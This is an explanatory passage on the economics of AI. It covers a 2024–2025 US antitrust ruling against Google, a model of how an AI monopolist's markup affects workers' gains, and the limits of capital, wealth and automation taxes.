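Competition authorities have had mixed success against large technology companies. An American judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in search. In September 2025 he ordered the company to share some data with rivals and barred it from making exclusive contracts, including for its AI app, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. He thought AI companies had already begun to compete with Google.

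*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) uses a model to show why competition matters to workers. AI raises some workers' pay and lowers others', and the government taxes the winners to compensate the losers. If one company controls AI, this tax can leave all workers better off only if AI's productivity grows faster than the company's markup, the ratio of its price to its costs. For example, if AI becomes 20% more productive and the markup rises by 10%, the work AI does becomes about 8% cheaper and there is a gain to share, but if the markup rises by 30%, the work becomes about 8% more expensive. In the model, a cap on the price of AI or a 100% tax on the monopolist's profit solves the problem, though in practice the profit tax would leave little reason to develop AI.

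The main objection to relying on competition is that it also makes AI cheaper for employers who want to replace workers. People who fear losing control of AI add that competition already pushes companies to spend too little on safety.

Taxes on capital could reach the owners more directly. Acemoğlu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of about 25% or more, but equipment and software at only about 5% after the tax cuts of 2017. Congress reduced taxes on equipment further in July 2025, when it permanently allowed firms to deduct the full cost of new equipment at once. South Korea, by contrast, reduced a tax break for investment in automation in 2017. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development counted 12 member countries with an annual tax on wealth in 1990, but only four in 2017.

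Governments dropped these taxes partly because they raised little money and rich people could move or hide their wealth. A tax on automation also has to distinguish a program that replaces a clerk from one that helps her, and the same program may do both. The tax on rents in Friedman's example avoids these problems because nobody can move land abroad. If only one country taxed data centres heavily, companies might build them elsewhere while that country's employers went on using the same AI over the internet.
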